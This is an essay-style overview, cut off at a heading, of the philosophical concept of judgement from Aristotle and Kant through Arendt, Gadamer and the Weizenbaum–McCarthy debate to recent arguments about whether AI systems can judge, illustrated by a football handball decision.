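# Human Judgement in the Age of Intelligent Machines: The Philosophical Revival of a Concept

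## What is judgement?

Judgement is the capacity to decide what a particular case calls for when no rule settles the matter by itself. The word also covers the exercise of that capacity and, in a court, the result. A doctor needs judgement when a patient's symptoms fit two textbook descriptions, and a magistrate needs it to choose a sentence within the range that a statute allows. Logicians have used the word more loosely for any assertion, such as "all bodies are divisible", and psychologists use it for almost any estimate, such as a guess at a distance. Philosophers have lately revived the narrower concept, which concerns cases that the rules leave open.

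Judgement is an old concept. The Greek verb *krinein* meant to separate, to choose and to decide a dispute, and the related noun *krisis* was used for both a court's verdict and the turning point of an illness. Interest has returned because machines now make or shape many decisions that people used to make, such as who gets a loan and what a medical scan shows. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such machines judge at all, how well people judge, and what people may lose by handing the work over. These disputes depend on what judgement is, and the main accounts of it come from writers most of whom were not thinking about machines.

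### Deciding, predicting, applying a rule, judging

Late in a football match, a defender slides to block a cross. The ball, struck from two metres away, hits his outstretched arm inside the penalty area. Handling the ball is an offence if the player does it deliberately or if his arm makes his body unnaturally bigger. The referee has a few seconds to decide whether either is true.

A referee has to decide, which only means settling on whether to blow the whistle or let play continue. She could do that by tossing a coin in her head, and she might be right half the time, but nobody would say she had judged the incident.

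A television pundit who says the referee will give a penalty is making a prediction. A statistical model that uses thousands of earlier incidents to put the chance of a penalty at 70 per cent is also making a prediction. The pundit's prediction is correct if the referee gives the penalty, whether or not she should have. A better model might predict what a panel of retired referees will conclude the next morning, and its output could be very good evidence about the right verdict. But it would still be a claim about what the panel will do, and the panel could not use it to reach its own verdict without circular reasoning.

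Some of the referee's work is close to pure rule-following. A goal counts when the whole ball has crossed the whole line. Cameras can establish whether it has, and once they do, competent officials have no reason to disagree.

The handball is different because, even once the facts are established, the referee still has to decide whether "unnaturally" applies. Two referees can watch the same replay, agree about the distance, the speed of the ball and the angle of the arm, and still disagree about the penalty. Sliding players put an arm out to support themselves, but also to block crosses. Working out which happened is an act of judgement, and it requires some sense of how bodies move in a slide, what the law against handling is for, and how the referee treated a similar incident before half-time. She owes the captain some kind of reason when he asks about her decision, which she could not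 give if she had tossed a coin.

It is also possible to judge without deciding. A spectator in the stand may judge the incident carefully but decide nothing, because her verdict has no consequences.

### Practical wisdom

The oldest account of judgement still in regular use comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (c. 350 BCE). Book VI begins by observing that advice to act "as the right rule dictates" is true but uninformative, like telling a sick person to take whatever medicines a doctor would prescribe. Connecting general advice to a particular situation requires a virtue Aristotle calls *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. It is the ability to deliberate well about what is good for one's life as a whole, not merely for one's health or strength.

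Practical wisdom cannot be a science in Aristotle's sense, because science demonstrates what could not be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about that. Practical wisdom concerns action, which always takes place in particular circumstances. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, and someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. Deliberation can therefore go wrong about the general truth (that heavy water is bad to drink) or about the particular case (that this water is heavy), just as our referee may misremember the law or misjudge the arm. Aristotle considers grasping the particular a kind of perception, although no single sense provides it, and compares it to seeing that the figure in front of one is a triangle.

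This explains why practical wisdom comes late. Aristotle observes that the young can excel at geometry, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because particulars become familiar only through experience, which takes time. He advises listening to what experienced people say even when they cannot prove it, "because experience has given them an eye they see aright". But some people judge badly despite long experience, and Book VI contains no test for telling good judgement from mere confidence. Aristotle starts with people whom everyone already credits with practical wisdom, such as Pericles, and works out from them what it is.

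Aristotle contrasts *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, with *techne*, skill in making, which older translations call "art". The builder's skill aims at a house, which is separate from the building of it, whereas the aim of good action is acting well itself. The two also differ when someone errs on purpose. A potter who deliberately spoils a pot, perhaps to show an apprentice what goes wrong, is a better potter than one who spoils it by accident. But someone who knowingly treats a friend badly shows that he lacks practical wisdom.

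Modern writers often turn Aristotle's distinction between techne (craft) and phronesis (practical wisdom) into a contrast between following procedures and using good sense. *Reason v. Rule* (Ganz 2026), for example, describes techne as a set of procedures or fixed rules for producing things. Aristotle defines it more broadly, as a reasoned capacity to make. His own example of the need to know particulars, that chicken is wholesome, comes from medicine, which is a craft. Skilled makers also have to see what the case in front of them requires. Techne and phronesis differ in the end they serve and in what a person's mistakes reveal about him.

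For Aristotle, cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, and a scoundrel may have plenty of it. Practical wisdom is cleverness directed at a good goal. Since vice distorts a person's view of what is worth pursuing, Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. If he is right, judgement cannot be separated from a person's character and used for any purpose. Many later writers keep his attention to particulars but drop this claim without comment.

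In the same book, he writes that practical wisdom issues commands, while "understanding" only judges what someone else proposes, like the spectator in the stand. He uses *gnome*, the Greek word closest to "judgement", to mean the correct perception of what is equitable, or fair to the people in the particular case.

### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant identified the same gap between rule and case when writing about logic. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, A132–134), he distinguishes understanding, the mind's power of having rules, from judgement, its power of telling whether a given thing falls under a rule. He then argues that logic could not provide rules for judgement.

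In the handball case, the referee has a rule that an arm that makes the body unnaturally bigger is an offence, but she is unsure whether this arm does so. The lawmakers add a second rule, that an arm is unnatural when the player's movement does not explain its position. She then has to decide whether this player's slide explains the position of his arm. A third rule might be that a movement explains an arm's position when most players making that movement would hold the arm there. She would still have to decide whether he was sliding to block the ball or to win it, and which players count for the comparison. Because each new rule is general, it leaves open whether it covers the case in hand, and a further rule to settle that question would leave open another. If applying a rule always required a rule for applying it, nobody could ever apply one. People do apply rules, so at some point a person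 must apply one without a further rule to guide the application.

Allison (2001) writes in *Kant's Theory of Taste* that at some point one must simply be able to see whether a case is an instance of a rule. He adds that practical deliberation depends on this ability as much as knowledge does.

The lawmakers could not stop the regress with a number. If they penalised every player whose arm was more than thirty degrees from the body when the ball hit it, there would be fewer disputes, but an official would still have to choose the frame in which ball meets arm, draw a line through a twisting torso, and decide how to measure an arm bent at the elbow. The rule would also penalise some players whom nobody thinks guilty. Precision reduces the judging done on the pitch and moves some of it to the people who pick the number, but whoever applies the rule always has some judging left to do.

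Kant concludes from this argument that schools can teach rules but not the ability to use them, which is a talent that one can practise. A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules of the profession well enough to teach them and still make mistakes in applying them. Such a person may have had too little training through examples and real cases, or may lack the natural gift. Kant calls this lack stupidity in a footnote and considers it incurable. He thinks examples sharpen judgement, and compares them to the walkers in which infants learn to walk. But he also distrusts them, because people who rely on examples start to use rules as formulas and stop asking what the rules are for. Like Aristotle, Kant thinks practice matters, but he attributes more to natural talent.

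He made an exception for a few basic concepts that all experience requires, such as cause, but not for concepts such as handball, negligence and pneumonia. He held that philosophy can specify in advance the conditions under which the basic concepts apply.

### Determining and reflecting judgement

Judgement as described so far starts with a rule, but Kant's third *Critique*, the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), describes it more broadly as the capacity to think the particular as contained under the universal. Hannah Ginsborg's *Thinking the particular as contained under the universal* (2006) takes its title from this phrase. Kant calls judgement determining when a person already has the universal (a rule, a principle, a law) and places the particular under it, and reflecting when the person has only the particular and must look for a universal to fit it. Older translations use "determinant"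 and "reflective".

The referee applying the law of handball is making a difficult determining judgement. Suppose instead that a forward flicks the ball up under his shirt without using his hands and runs with it into the goal. The referee is sure that something is wrong before she can name the offence. It might be a kind of handling, since he is carrying the ball, or a kind of obstruction, since no defender can fairly get at it. She is looking for a concept that makes sense of the case, and her choice may guide the next referee who sees the trick.

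Kant's own examples come from science and from beauty. A naturalist looking for the kind that unfamiliar specimens belong to assumes that nature is orderly enough for human concepts to apply to it, which Kant thought nobody could prove. Judgements of beauty are stranger because the search never ends in a rule, and no list of properties proves that a flower is beautiful. Yet anyone who calls it beautiful, rather than merely reporting that they like it, expects others to agree and thinks that those who don't are missing something. Much later writing about judgement starts from this combination of expecting agreement and having no proof that could compel it.

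The two kinds of judgement work together more closely than their definitions suggest. Allison, largely following the Kant scholar Béatrice Longuenesse, points out that to judge that a body is divisible, one must first recognise it as a body, which requires a concept formed by earlier reflection. Kant describes someone who sees a spruce, a willow and a linden, notices that each has a trunk, branches and leaves, sets aside the differences, and so arrives at the concept of a tree. But this does not explain how anyone would know to pick out trunks and branches without already having the concept. Allison draws an answer from Longuenesse: perception can follow a pattern before the perceiver can state it. A person may reliably tell a spruce from a willow without being able to list the features of either, and form the stated concept later by reflecting on the pattern. Allison finds this plausible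 as a reading of Kant but "seriously underdeveloped" as a theory. It does suggest that the regress might end in a practised ability to tell cases apart that nobody has put into words.

### Other people's standpoints

Kant argued that a judgement can be more than a private reaction even when no rule or proof settles it, because a person can test it by thinking from the standpoint of everyone else. This means comparing it more with the judgements others might make than with those they have actually made. He called this an enlarged way of thinking and discussed it mostly in connection with taste.

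The political theorist Hannah Arendt applied the idea to politics in *Between Past and Future*, where she remarked that Kant had discovered it without seeing its political importance. Her essay "Truth and Politics" describes forming an opinion as a kind of representation, in which a person considers an issue from several viewpoints by bringing to mind the standpoints of people who are absent. The person keeps their own identity while thinking from a position they do not occupy. Arendt distinguishes this from empathy, which would mean trying to feel what someone else feels, and from counting heads in order to join the majority. The referee might ask how the incident looks to a defender who had no time to move his arm, and to an attacker whose cross would have reached a team-mate, without adopting either player's opinion. Arendt holds that the more standpoints a person can consider, the more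 valid the conclusion will be. In her view, the only condition is freedom from one's own private interests, and the usual failure is a lack of imagination.

She separates opinion sharply from fact. Representative thinking does not apply to the fact that German troops invaded Belgium in August 1914, which no variety of viewpoints can alter. Facts inform judgement and set its limits. Whether the ball touched the arm is also a question of fact, and considering many perspectives would not justify a referee's wrong answer.

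Correia explains in *Political judgment and the constitution of the common in Arendt* that, for Arendt, people are assured that the world is real because others see and hear the same things. This idea underlies her account of judgement, so isolation damages judgement by removing the common world that judgements are about. But her account lacks a check on how people imagine other standpoints. Someone can picture the standpoints of absent people lazily or to his own advantage, and this may feel to him just like doing it well. Arendt did limit a judgement's validity to those whose standpoints the judge has taken into account, so anyone left out has grounds to contest it.

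### What people bring to a case

Arendt describes what a person can do to get beyond a first reaction. In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer was more interested in where first reactions come from. His term is *Vorurteil*, the ordinary German word for prejudice, which he uses literally to mean a judgement made beforehand. Enlightenment thinkers wanted to clear prejudices away and let reason start afresh. Gadamer regarded this ambition as itself a prejudice, "the prejudice against prejudice itself". In his view, human reason always works from inside some historical situation, and a person's prejudgements, far more than conclusions reached by reflection, make up what he or she historically is.

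A clever reader who had never seen a game of football could recite the sentence about the unnatural arm from the laws, but would have no idea how to apply it. The referee understands "unnatural" because she has watched thousands of bodies run and fall, and because she learned words such as "foul" and "advantage" among people who already used them. She could not list everything she learned this way, but she brought it with her to the incident, and without it she would see a ball and an arm but nothing to judge.

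Wachterhauser (2009), in *Prejudice, Reason and Force*, notes that no part of *Truth and Method* has drawn more controversy than Gadamer's treatment of "prejudice", and defends it against the charge of excusing parochial thinking. He reads Gadamer as claiming that all human understanding is finite and rests on tacit commitments that shape how people grasp a subject. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900—2002)*, Gadamer was not hostile to method and objected only to its totalising tendencies, particularly the idea that a set of criteria could exhaust truth. He also drew directly on Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* traces his use of phronesis to his teacher Martin Heidegger, who understood it as insight into one's own concrete situation.

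The serious objection is that a tradition passes on errors along with everything else. A referee may have absorbed both a sense of how a body slides and a sense that players from certain teams are cheats. Gadamer accepted that only some prejudices are legitimate and that critical reason has countless others to overcome. It is much less clear how someone inside a tradition can tell which are which. Encounters with people who see the matter differently must be part of the answer, and here Arendt's exercise helps more in practice than anything in Gadamer's account of tradition.

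### What the regress proves

Kant's argument shows that explicit rules are never enough. Using a rulebook, however long, depends on an ability that the rulebook does not contain, so better rules cannot entirely replace judgement. Rules are still worth having, because they rule out most verdicts in most cases and let other people check the result.

The regress argument does not show that only human beings can have the missing ability, because its premises are about rules, not human minds. Kant called this ability mother-wit and located it in people, but he did so because of the rest of his philosophy. Even the philosophers in this tradition did not limit it strictly to humans. Aristotle reports that people ascribe practical wisdom to lower animals that show foresight about their own lives. Kant granted, in a passage that Allison quotes, that "even animals reflect, though only instinctively".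 He denied that animals have concepts, which is a substantial difference, but he did not derive it from the regress.

Many things can stop the regress. A thermostat switches the heating on at eighteen degrees without consulting a rule about how to apply "eighteen degrees". One may reasonably reply that a thermostat merely conforms to a rule and does not follow one, but the regress does not explain that difference. Every judge must be able to act without a further rule, but this ability is not enough to make something a judge. Kant's argument alone therefore does not settle whether a system is a judge if it has learned from examples to sort handballs, with no stated definition of "unnatural".

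The argument also does not show that people take the unguided step well. How often they do is an empirical question. Two referees can each "simply see" the answer and disagree. Where rules run out, bias, fatigue and guesswork can affect a decision just as skill can.

### Four features of judgement

The regress does not distinguish judgement from everything else that acts without a further rule, so a fuller description has to draw on all of these accounts. Four features recur in them, with different emphasis.

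The first feature of judgement is attention to the particular. Aristotle stresses it most, in his examples of chicken and heavy water. A person who judges responds to details of the case that nobody listed in advance as relevant, and would change the verdict if those details were different.

Judgement also operates without a rule that decides the case, an idea that comes from Kant. Several rules usually bear on the case, but none settles it. In what Kant calls reflecting judgement, the person judging must even find the concept that the case falls under.

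A person who makes a judgement is also answerable for it. The judgement can be mistaken, and others can reasonably ask the person for reasons and sometimes for an apology or a remedy. Part of this idea is in Kant's remarks on beauty, where to judge is to claim the agreement of others without being able to force it. Arendt develops the idea further, because for her those others are the people whose standpoints the judge should have considered. Aristotle says less about giving reasons and is willing to trust experienced people who cannot give any.

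The last feature is a point of view from which things matter. For Aristotle it is a conception of the good life, which only someone of decent character can see. Gadamer finds it in the language and history to which a person belongs. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, writing about computers, makes a related idea central when he defines judgement as thought committed to the world it is about. Such a point of view is compatible with the impartiality that Arendt requires. A referee should not care which side wins, but she must care whether the game is fair, or she would have no reason to look closely at the arm.

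## How did judgement come to be set against calculation?

Aristotle and Kant worried about people who know the general rule but misread the case, not about calculation. The contrast between judgement and calculation came later, in reply to philosophers who held that reasoning is calculation.

### Reason as reckoning

Thomas Hobbes stated that view most bluntly in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Reason, and Science*, he describes reasoning as adding parts into a sum or subtracting one sum from another, and applies this to words as well as numbers. Political writers add up agreements to find people's duties, and lawyers add the law to the facts to find what is right or wrong in someone's conduct. Hobbes thinks reason has no use where there is nothing to add or subtract.

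On this view, the referee adds the handball law to the position of the arm to get the penalty. But Hobbes defines reason as reckoning with general names that people have agreed on, and two referees may not agree to call this arm's position "unnatural". Hobbes partly saw this difficulty, and he too needed a judge, though mainly to end the quarrel. Later in the chapter, he compares a dispute in reasoning to a dispute over an account, and says that both sides must accept the verdict of an arbitrator or judge, or come to blows.

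A century later the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, called calculation the foundation of all intellectual operations, including judgement. He belonged to a line of thinkers who hoped to reduce good sense to a calculus, using probability to measure how firmly a reasonable person should believe something. His best-known theorem shows that if three jurors vote independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and that this figure approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows. The theorem can help a legislator choose the size of a jury, but it takes as given the 60 per cent, which depends on how well the jurors judge.

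Condorcet thought enlightenment required a moral component and a certain sensibility as well as arithmetic, as the historian of science Lorraine Daston explains in a 2007 essay on him.

Calculation was once a prestigious skill, and people took feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius. In *What Are Rules For?*, an interview with Desai-Geller, Daston describes how it lost that standing. In the early seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler complained endlessly about his calculations but never doubted that they were an astronomer's work. Large observatories later broke such calculations into small steps and gave them to schoolboys, then to women, whom they could pay half as much. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony had to recompute hundreds of thousands of logarithms. He had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in a pin factory, so he split the work into additions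 and subtractions and hired servants who had lost their places in aristocratic households. The British mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that if such people could do the work, so could a machine.

Daston remarks in a 2017 lecture that calculation has now almost ceased to count as an intellectual activity. But she does not think calculating machines led directly to artificial intelligence. Daston (2018) argues in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that people first had to find it both possible and desirable to reduce intelligence to calculation.

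This history is awkward for anyone who ranks judgement above calculation. People stopped admiring calculation when servants and machines could do it, without having discovered anything new about thought. In the 1920s fourteen experts defined intelligence by abstract thinking, problem solving, adaptation to new surroundings and the capacity to learn. Machines now do all of these, and newer definitions stress other things. The concept of judgement is far older than the machines, so a sceptic would be unfair to dismiss it as just the latest name for whatever they cannot yet do. But the objection is reasonable against any defence of judgement that rests only on what machines currently fail at.

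### Thick rules and thin rules

Daston's book *Rules* (2022) suggests that the opposition between judgement and rules is fairly recent. She calls a rule "thick" when it allows for an unpredictable world and leaves discretion to the person applying it. A "thin" rule assumes a stable world and leaves little discretion. Its model is the algorithm, a fixed series of steps for reaching a result. Her introduction, *Clues to a Hidden History*, also distinguishes rules by whether they are applied flexibly or rigidly and whether their scope is general or specific.

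A rule could once even be a person. The Sydney Review of Books, in a review of *Rules*, cites the eighteenth-century French *Encyclopédie*, which gave the life of Christ as the "rule or model for Christians". A believer who follows such a rule has to work out what imitation requires in situations that Christ never faced. Judgement was thus part of following a rule, and it began to look like an alternative to rules only as thin rules became standard.

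Daston came to the subject through the Cold War. Each side in a nuclear standoff had to be able to predict the other's moves, which favoured transparent, automatic rules. She first saw the history as a steady shift from thick rules to thin ones. The pandemic changed her mind, because rules that had seemed permanent collapsed within a week. She now describes thin rules as working on islands of stability, which people build with technology and political will but an unforeseen event can destroy. British officials who took rules from Victorian London to India soon adjusted them to local circumstances. Daston sees the same weakness in machine learning, because the examples a system learns from all come from the past.

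If she is right, how much judgement a task needs depends partly on how stable its surroundings are. For example, cameras can determine whether a goal was scored because the goal line doesn't move.

### The planners of the Vietnam War

Hannah Arendt turned the contrast between judgement and calculation into an accusation. In June 1971, newspapers began to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret forty-seven-volume government history of American policy in Vietnam that the analyst Daniel Ellsberg had copied. The literary scholar David Bromwich recounts in *The Evolution of the Political Lie* that false official claims of progress in the war had already sharpened Arendt's interest in lying by democracies. She reviewed the Papers that November in *Lying in Politics* (Arendt, 1971). Many of the lies were already known by then. The Hannah Arendt Center (2011) notes that the public knew about the phony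 body counts before the Papers appeared. Arendt wanted to know how intelligent officials could have gone so wrong.

Arendt's answer was that the planners "did not judge; they calculated". They prided themselves on being rational and looked for formulas that would make political events as predictable as physical ones. They put percentages on the risks and returns of possible actions. Reading their memos, she had the impression that someone had let a computer loose in South-East Asia.

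Arendt's objection is that a physicist can find laws because physical events repeat, whereas a statesman has at most precedents to go on, because political events involve people who may each do something nobody foresaw. An estimate that a bombing campaign has a 70 per cent chance of breaking an enemy's will is not based on a long run of similar campaigns. But it looks like the kind of figure an engineer might give for the failure of a bridge, and Arendt thought this resemblance made the planners so confident that they hardly needed to deceive themselves.

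She also observed that the intelligence agencies had often reported the facts accurately and that the planners had ignored them. This complicates her charge, because better figures were available and somebody still had to decide that they mattered.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up Arendt's contrast in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist in conversation, and he was disturbed that users thought it understood them. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, adds a personal motive. Weizenbaum was born in Germany, and the conduct of German academics under Hitler troubled him when he considered his own colleagues.

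He too used the example of a referee. If the rules of a game were complete and consistent, he argued, no two referees could disagree about a situation, and "judgment" would be the wrong word for working out the only possible result. According to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Just Tech's summary of the book, he called this kind of activity "deciding", which a programmer can hand to a machine. He used "choosing" for what comes from judgement and can take account of emotions and other things that have no place in a formula.

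Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, but that people ought not to give them such tasks. His reasons were that computers would reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", and that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise.

The first reason is supposed to hold even if somebody built a wise computer, which would remove the second. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, says that he sets no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but that its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because it would learn about the world through a different history from a human being's.

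John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, published a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. He agreed that if a task should not be done at all, computers should not do it. But he thought psychotherapy was sometimes worth doing, and he saw no objection to a program that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this would do too much harm to human culture.

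McCarthy (1976) answered within days in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. If lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, he wrote, then it does not cure anyone. This is a good reply because it makes Weizenbaum's fear testable. A trial could check whether patients came to think of themselves as objects, and if they did, the treatment would have failed. The reply answers the worry about culture less well, since a practice might help each patient and still change how everyone thinks about people. McCarthy had no actual program to defend, and he thought it was too early to work on a computer psychotherapist.

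He also denied that a different history must prevent understanding. He pointed out that people who are deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly like other people's. The example shows that someone can lack much ordinary experience and still understand human affairs. But deaf-blind people have bodies, families and friends, so it does not show that a computer could do without all of these. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) said that a program might one day know more about humans than they know about themselves. He called this just an opinion, and compared the dispute to one about whether humanity will ever travel to other galaxies.

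McCarthy explained failures like Vietnam differently. He wrote that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies with the assumptions, not with rationality. Arendt could accept much of this, since the planners did start from wrong assumptions even though better information was available to them. Checking an assumption may itself involve calculation, but at some point a person has to decide whether the model leaves out something important, so McCarthy's defence shifts the blame from calculation to someone's judgement.

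Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, was a fairer critic. His *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) reduces the book to a short argument. On this summary, Weizenbaum holds that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe. He concludes that it is wrong to use computers for human affairs that require understanding and empathy.

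Buchanan doubted the first premise, because treating someone as less than a whole person is sometimes right. Voters, for example, are better off when officials treat their ballots as anonymous. He also thought that the argument, pushed to extremes, would imply that the worst human decision-maker is preferable to the best possible program. He drew from the book the more modest lesson that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's output and remains able and willing to override it.

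Weizenbaum had asked whether the duty to protect life from being treated as an object really needed explaining. Buchanan's sharpest criticism was his reply that scientists who give no reasons for stopping research leave the public unable to make an informed decision. This weakens Weizenbaum's argument more than anything in McCarthy's review. If judgement includes being answerable to other people, an appeal to an inner voice that needs no explanation is a poor example of it.

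### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, is often grouped with Weizenbaum, but he made a different kind of claim. He argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that programs built from explicit rules would never match human skill, because skilled people do not work by rules. A beginner at chess counts the value of the pieces, while a master looks at the board and sees that one side is in trouble. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later argued that people gradually stop relying on the rules they were taught as they progress from novice to expert. A master asked to explain a move may offer a rule, but may not have used it to choose the move.

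Weizenbaum's claim was about what people ought to do with computers, so a more capable computer would not refute it, whereas Dreyfus predicted what a certain kind of computer would fail to do, and engineers could prove him wrong. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, exploited this weakness in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Dreyfus had suggested that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play table tennis. Papert answered that this was a routine question in control engineering and that the philosophers Dreyfus cited had nothing relevant to say about it. He granted that one of them, Maurice Merleau-Ponty, had something to teach about the social and psychological problems that robots would bring.

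Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of rules. Programs that recommended medical treatments from hand-written rules could miss what any doctor would see. Mycin, which advised on bacterial infections, would have prescribed only two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera, although the diarrhoea would have killed the patient long before the course ended.

The systems that later succeeded at language and images learn from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. Their success supports Dreyfus's account of skill but undercuts the conclusion that many readers drew from it. If expertise does not consist of rules, a machine can sort handballs well without a rule for "unnatural". Dreyfus also argued that a learning machine would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do, but the failure of rule-based programs does not support this further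 claim.

### Can calculation replace judgement?

All these critics feared that calculation was replacing judgement. In 2020 the philosopher Jeff Malpas wrote that people still commonly assume that judgement can be reduced to a quantitative process, and objected that facts always require interpretation. In 2024 another philosopher, Daniel Stader, challenged the critics themselves. They say that judgement and calculation differ in kind, but also that one is replacing the other, and he asks how either can do the other's job if they are so different.

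Stader argues that calculation has no purpose of its own. Someone could describe every step of the program that runs a traffic light and still not know what a traffic light is for. People also have to judge before there is anything to calculate. When a recipe calls for a dash of salt, a cook learns how much that is by tasting. The designer of an automatic baking machine must decide how much salt to add, when, and where in the bowl, and these choices become part of the machine. He thinks the same is true of systems that learn, because people choose the data, label examples, decide what counts as success and interpret the groupings the system produces.

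The program then treats these choices as settled. Stader follows Arendt, for whom a prejudice is an old judgement that was once based on experience but that people have carried forward without re-examining. In this sense, he says, people can use a program's output only in a prejudiced way. They can do so reflectively, if they know which judgements went into it, or unreflectively, if they take it for plain fact. On this account, judgement always remains but becomes harder to see and question.

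Stader's test case is Delphi, an experimental system that gives moral verdicts. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements that they paid online workers to provide. Asked "Can I kill a tyrant?", it answered that this was wrong, but when Stader capitalised "tyrant", it said that this was okay. The developers counted a verdict as correct if it matched the workers' answers, although they said that they did not endorse those answers. By this measure, they reported, Delphi was correct on 92.8 per cent of unseen examples, against 60.2 per cent for the language model GPT-3. Someone had to decide to use the workers' opinions as the standard, and a user who sees only the verdict cannot tell that from it.

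Stader's argument also leads to a third reading of Vietnam, in which the planners did exercise judgement but wrongly judged that their calculations represented reality well enough. This reading fits the evidence of the ignored intelligence reports better than Arendt's formula does.

But Stader's opening argument is too quick, because things of different kinds replace each other all the time. A lock can replace a guard without having eyesight or a sense of duty. If a bank once had an officer read each loan application and now refuses everyone below a certain score, nobody considers whether a particular applicant's bad year had an innocent cause. The people who set the score used judgement, but only once, and about applicants in general. Lawmakers who replaced "unnatural" with an angle of thirty degrees would likewise stop the referee from judging each case. Calculation can replace judgement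 of the particular case, which is the kind Aristotle cared about most.

Stader's account fits best when a program takes an input and returns an output. It fits less well with AI agents, which use a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. (A language model learns from large amounts of text to continue it, and is trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.) Suppose a council tells an agent to arrange replacement buses while a bridge is closed, stay within budget and leave nobody stranded. The agent reads timetables, requests prices, finds its first plan too expensive and drops an evening service that carries four passengers. The council set the overall purpose, as Stader would expect, but neither an official nor a programmer decided whether a two-hour wait counts as being stranded.

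Stader holds that a program cannot question its own starting points, whereas judgement is always open to revision. But the agent revised its plan when it received the prices, and it might also have asked the council what "stranded" meant. Stader could answer that this is only more calculation on new data, and that all of the agent's purposes come from people. That may be so, but his argument then depends on the premise that having purposes that come from people is not enough for judgement, and his examples of traffic lights and cake machines do not establish that premise.

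Stader also wants developers to disclose the human judgements behind a system's data and design, which he thinks matters more than the technical details. In the bus case, this would cover the council's instruction and how the developers trained the model, but nothing about the evening service. Somebody would have to keep a record of the agent's steps and read it to find that out.

### Who has revived the concept, and for what

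Some recent writers want to put the concept to practical use. From 2020 to 2023, Colin Allen, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, led *Practical Wisdom and Intelligent Machines*, a Templeton World Charity Foundation project on how to design the interaction between people and AI systems. Practical wisdom here means the experienced judgement of people who must correct a machine in real time while only partly understanding how it works. In Allen's view, good design can support judgement.

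The computer scientist Benjamin Recht uses the contrast between judgement and calculation to mark where computation stops being useful. Rushton reports in *Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision* that Recht's book offers a checklist for when machine learning will recognise patterns well: a stable pattern to find, plenty of data and computing power, no ordinary program that does the job, and little harm from a mistake. Predicting a protein's structure meets these conditions. Rushton's own example of a task that does not is managing people, which involves sensing that a colleague does not seem himself. Recht's version of the contrast allows the boundary to move as machines improve.

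Other philosophers, including Yuk Hui, who wrote *Kant Machine*, and Brian Cantwell Smith, ask what a machine would have to be in order to judge. Two essays from autumn 2026 are more about what people might lose.

In September John Ganz, an American political writer, argued that AI may have technique but cannot have practical wisdom. The new part of his case concerns taste, which technology leaders now say they look for when hiring. Ganz points out that taste is judgement without a rule. Good design is often simple, for example, but someone who applies simplicity as a procedure may produce something bland. He fears a culture that turns every such standard into a series of steps, and in which young people know fewer of the particular works and people that taste is about. He wants communities to debate and decide for themselves how to use AI, and thinks "it's creating ugly things" is a respectable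 argument to make.

His diagnosis relies on an old view of machines as rule-following. A model that learned from millions of designs is not applying a rule about simplicity, so if its work is bland, the cause must be something else, perhaps what its makers rewarded. The political proposal does not depend on the diagnosis, because citizens can judge that something is ugly without knowing how it was made.

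In *Do You Want a Human World?*, Bromwich (2026) sets thinking against problem-solving and relies more on experience than on practical wisdom. He argues that two people who know the same fact know the same thing, but that he and his friend John think differently about friendship because they have lived different lives. He adds that a person can change his mind without learning a new fact. Bromwich grants that a machine can produce a "credible counterfeit" of the decisions he might make from experience, but denies that it has had the experience.

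Better machines would therefore not weaken Bromwich's argument, but they would reduce what Recht reserves for people. Bromwich also differs from Ganz, who, much like Arendt, places judgement in a public that shares examples and argues over them. Bromwich instead values the thinking of one person with one body and one past, which not even his friend John can do for him.

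## Can a machine judge, or only reckon?

Some people think that machines judge badly, and others think that machines don't judge at all, however good the results. A referee who misreads a handball has judged badly, whereas a coin that happens to land on the right answer has not judged. A system that classified handballs more accurately than any referee in the league would refute the first objection but not the second, because a critic could still say that the system only produces the verdicts that good referees give, without judging.

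Philosophers mostly argue that machines do not judge, but they often illustrate this claim with machines' mistakes. Such mistakes are weak evidence for it, because people regularly make mistakes when they judge, too.

### Commitment to the world

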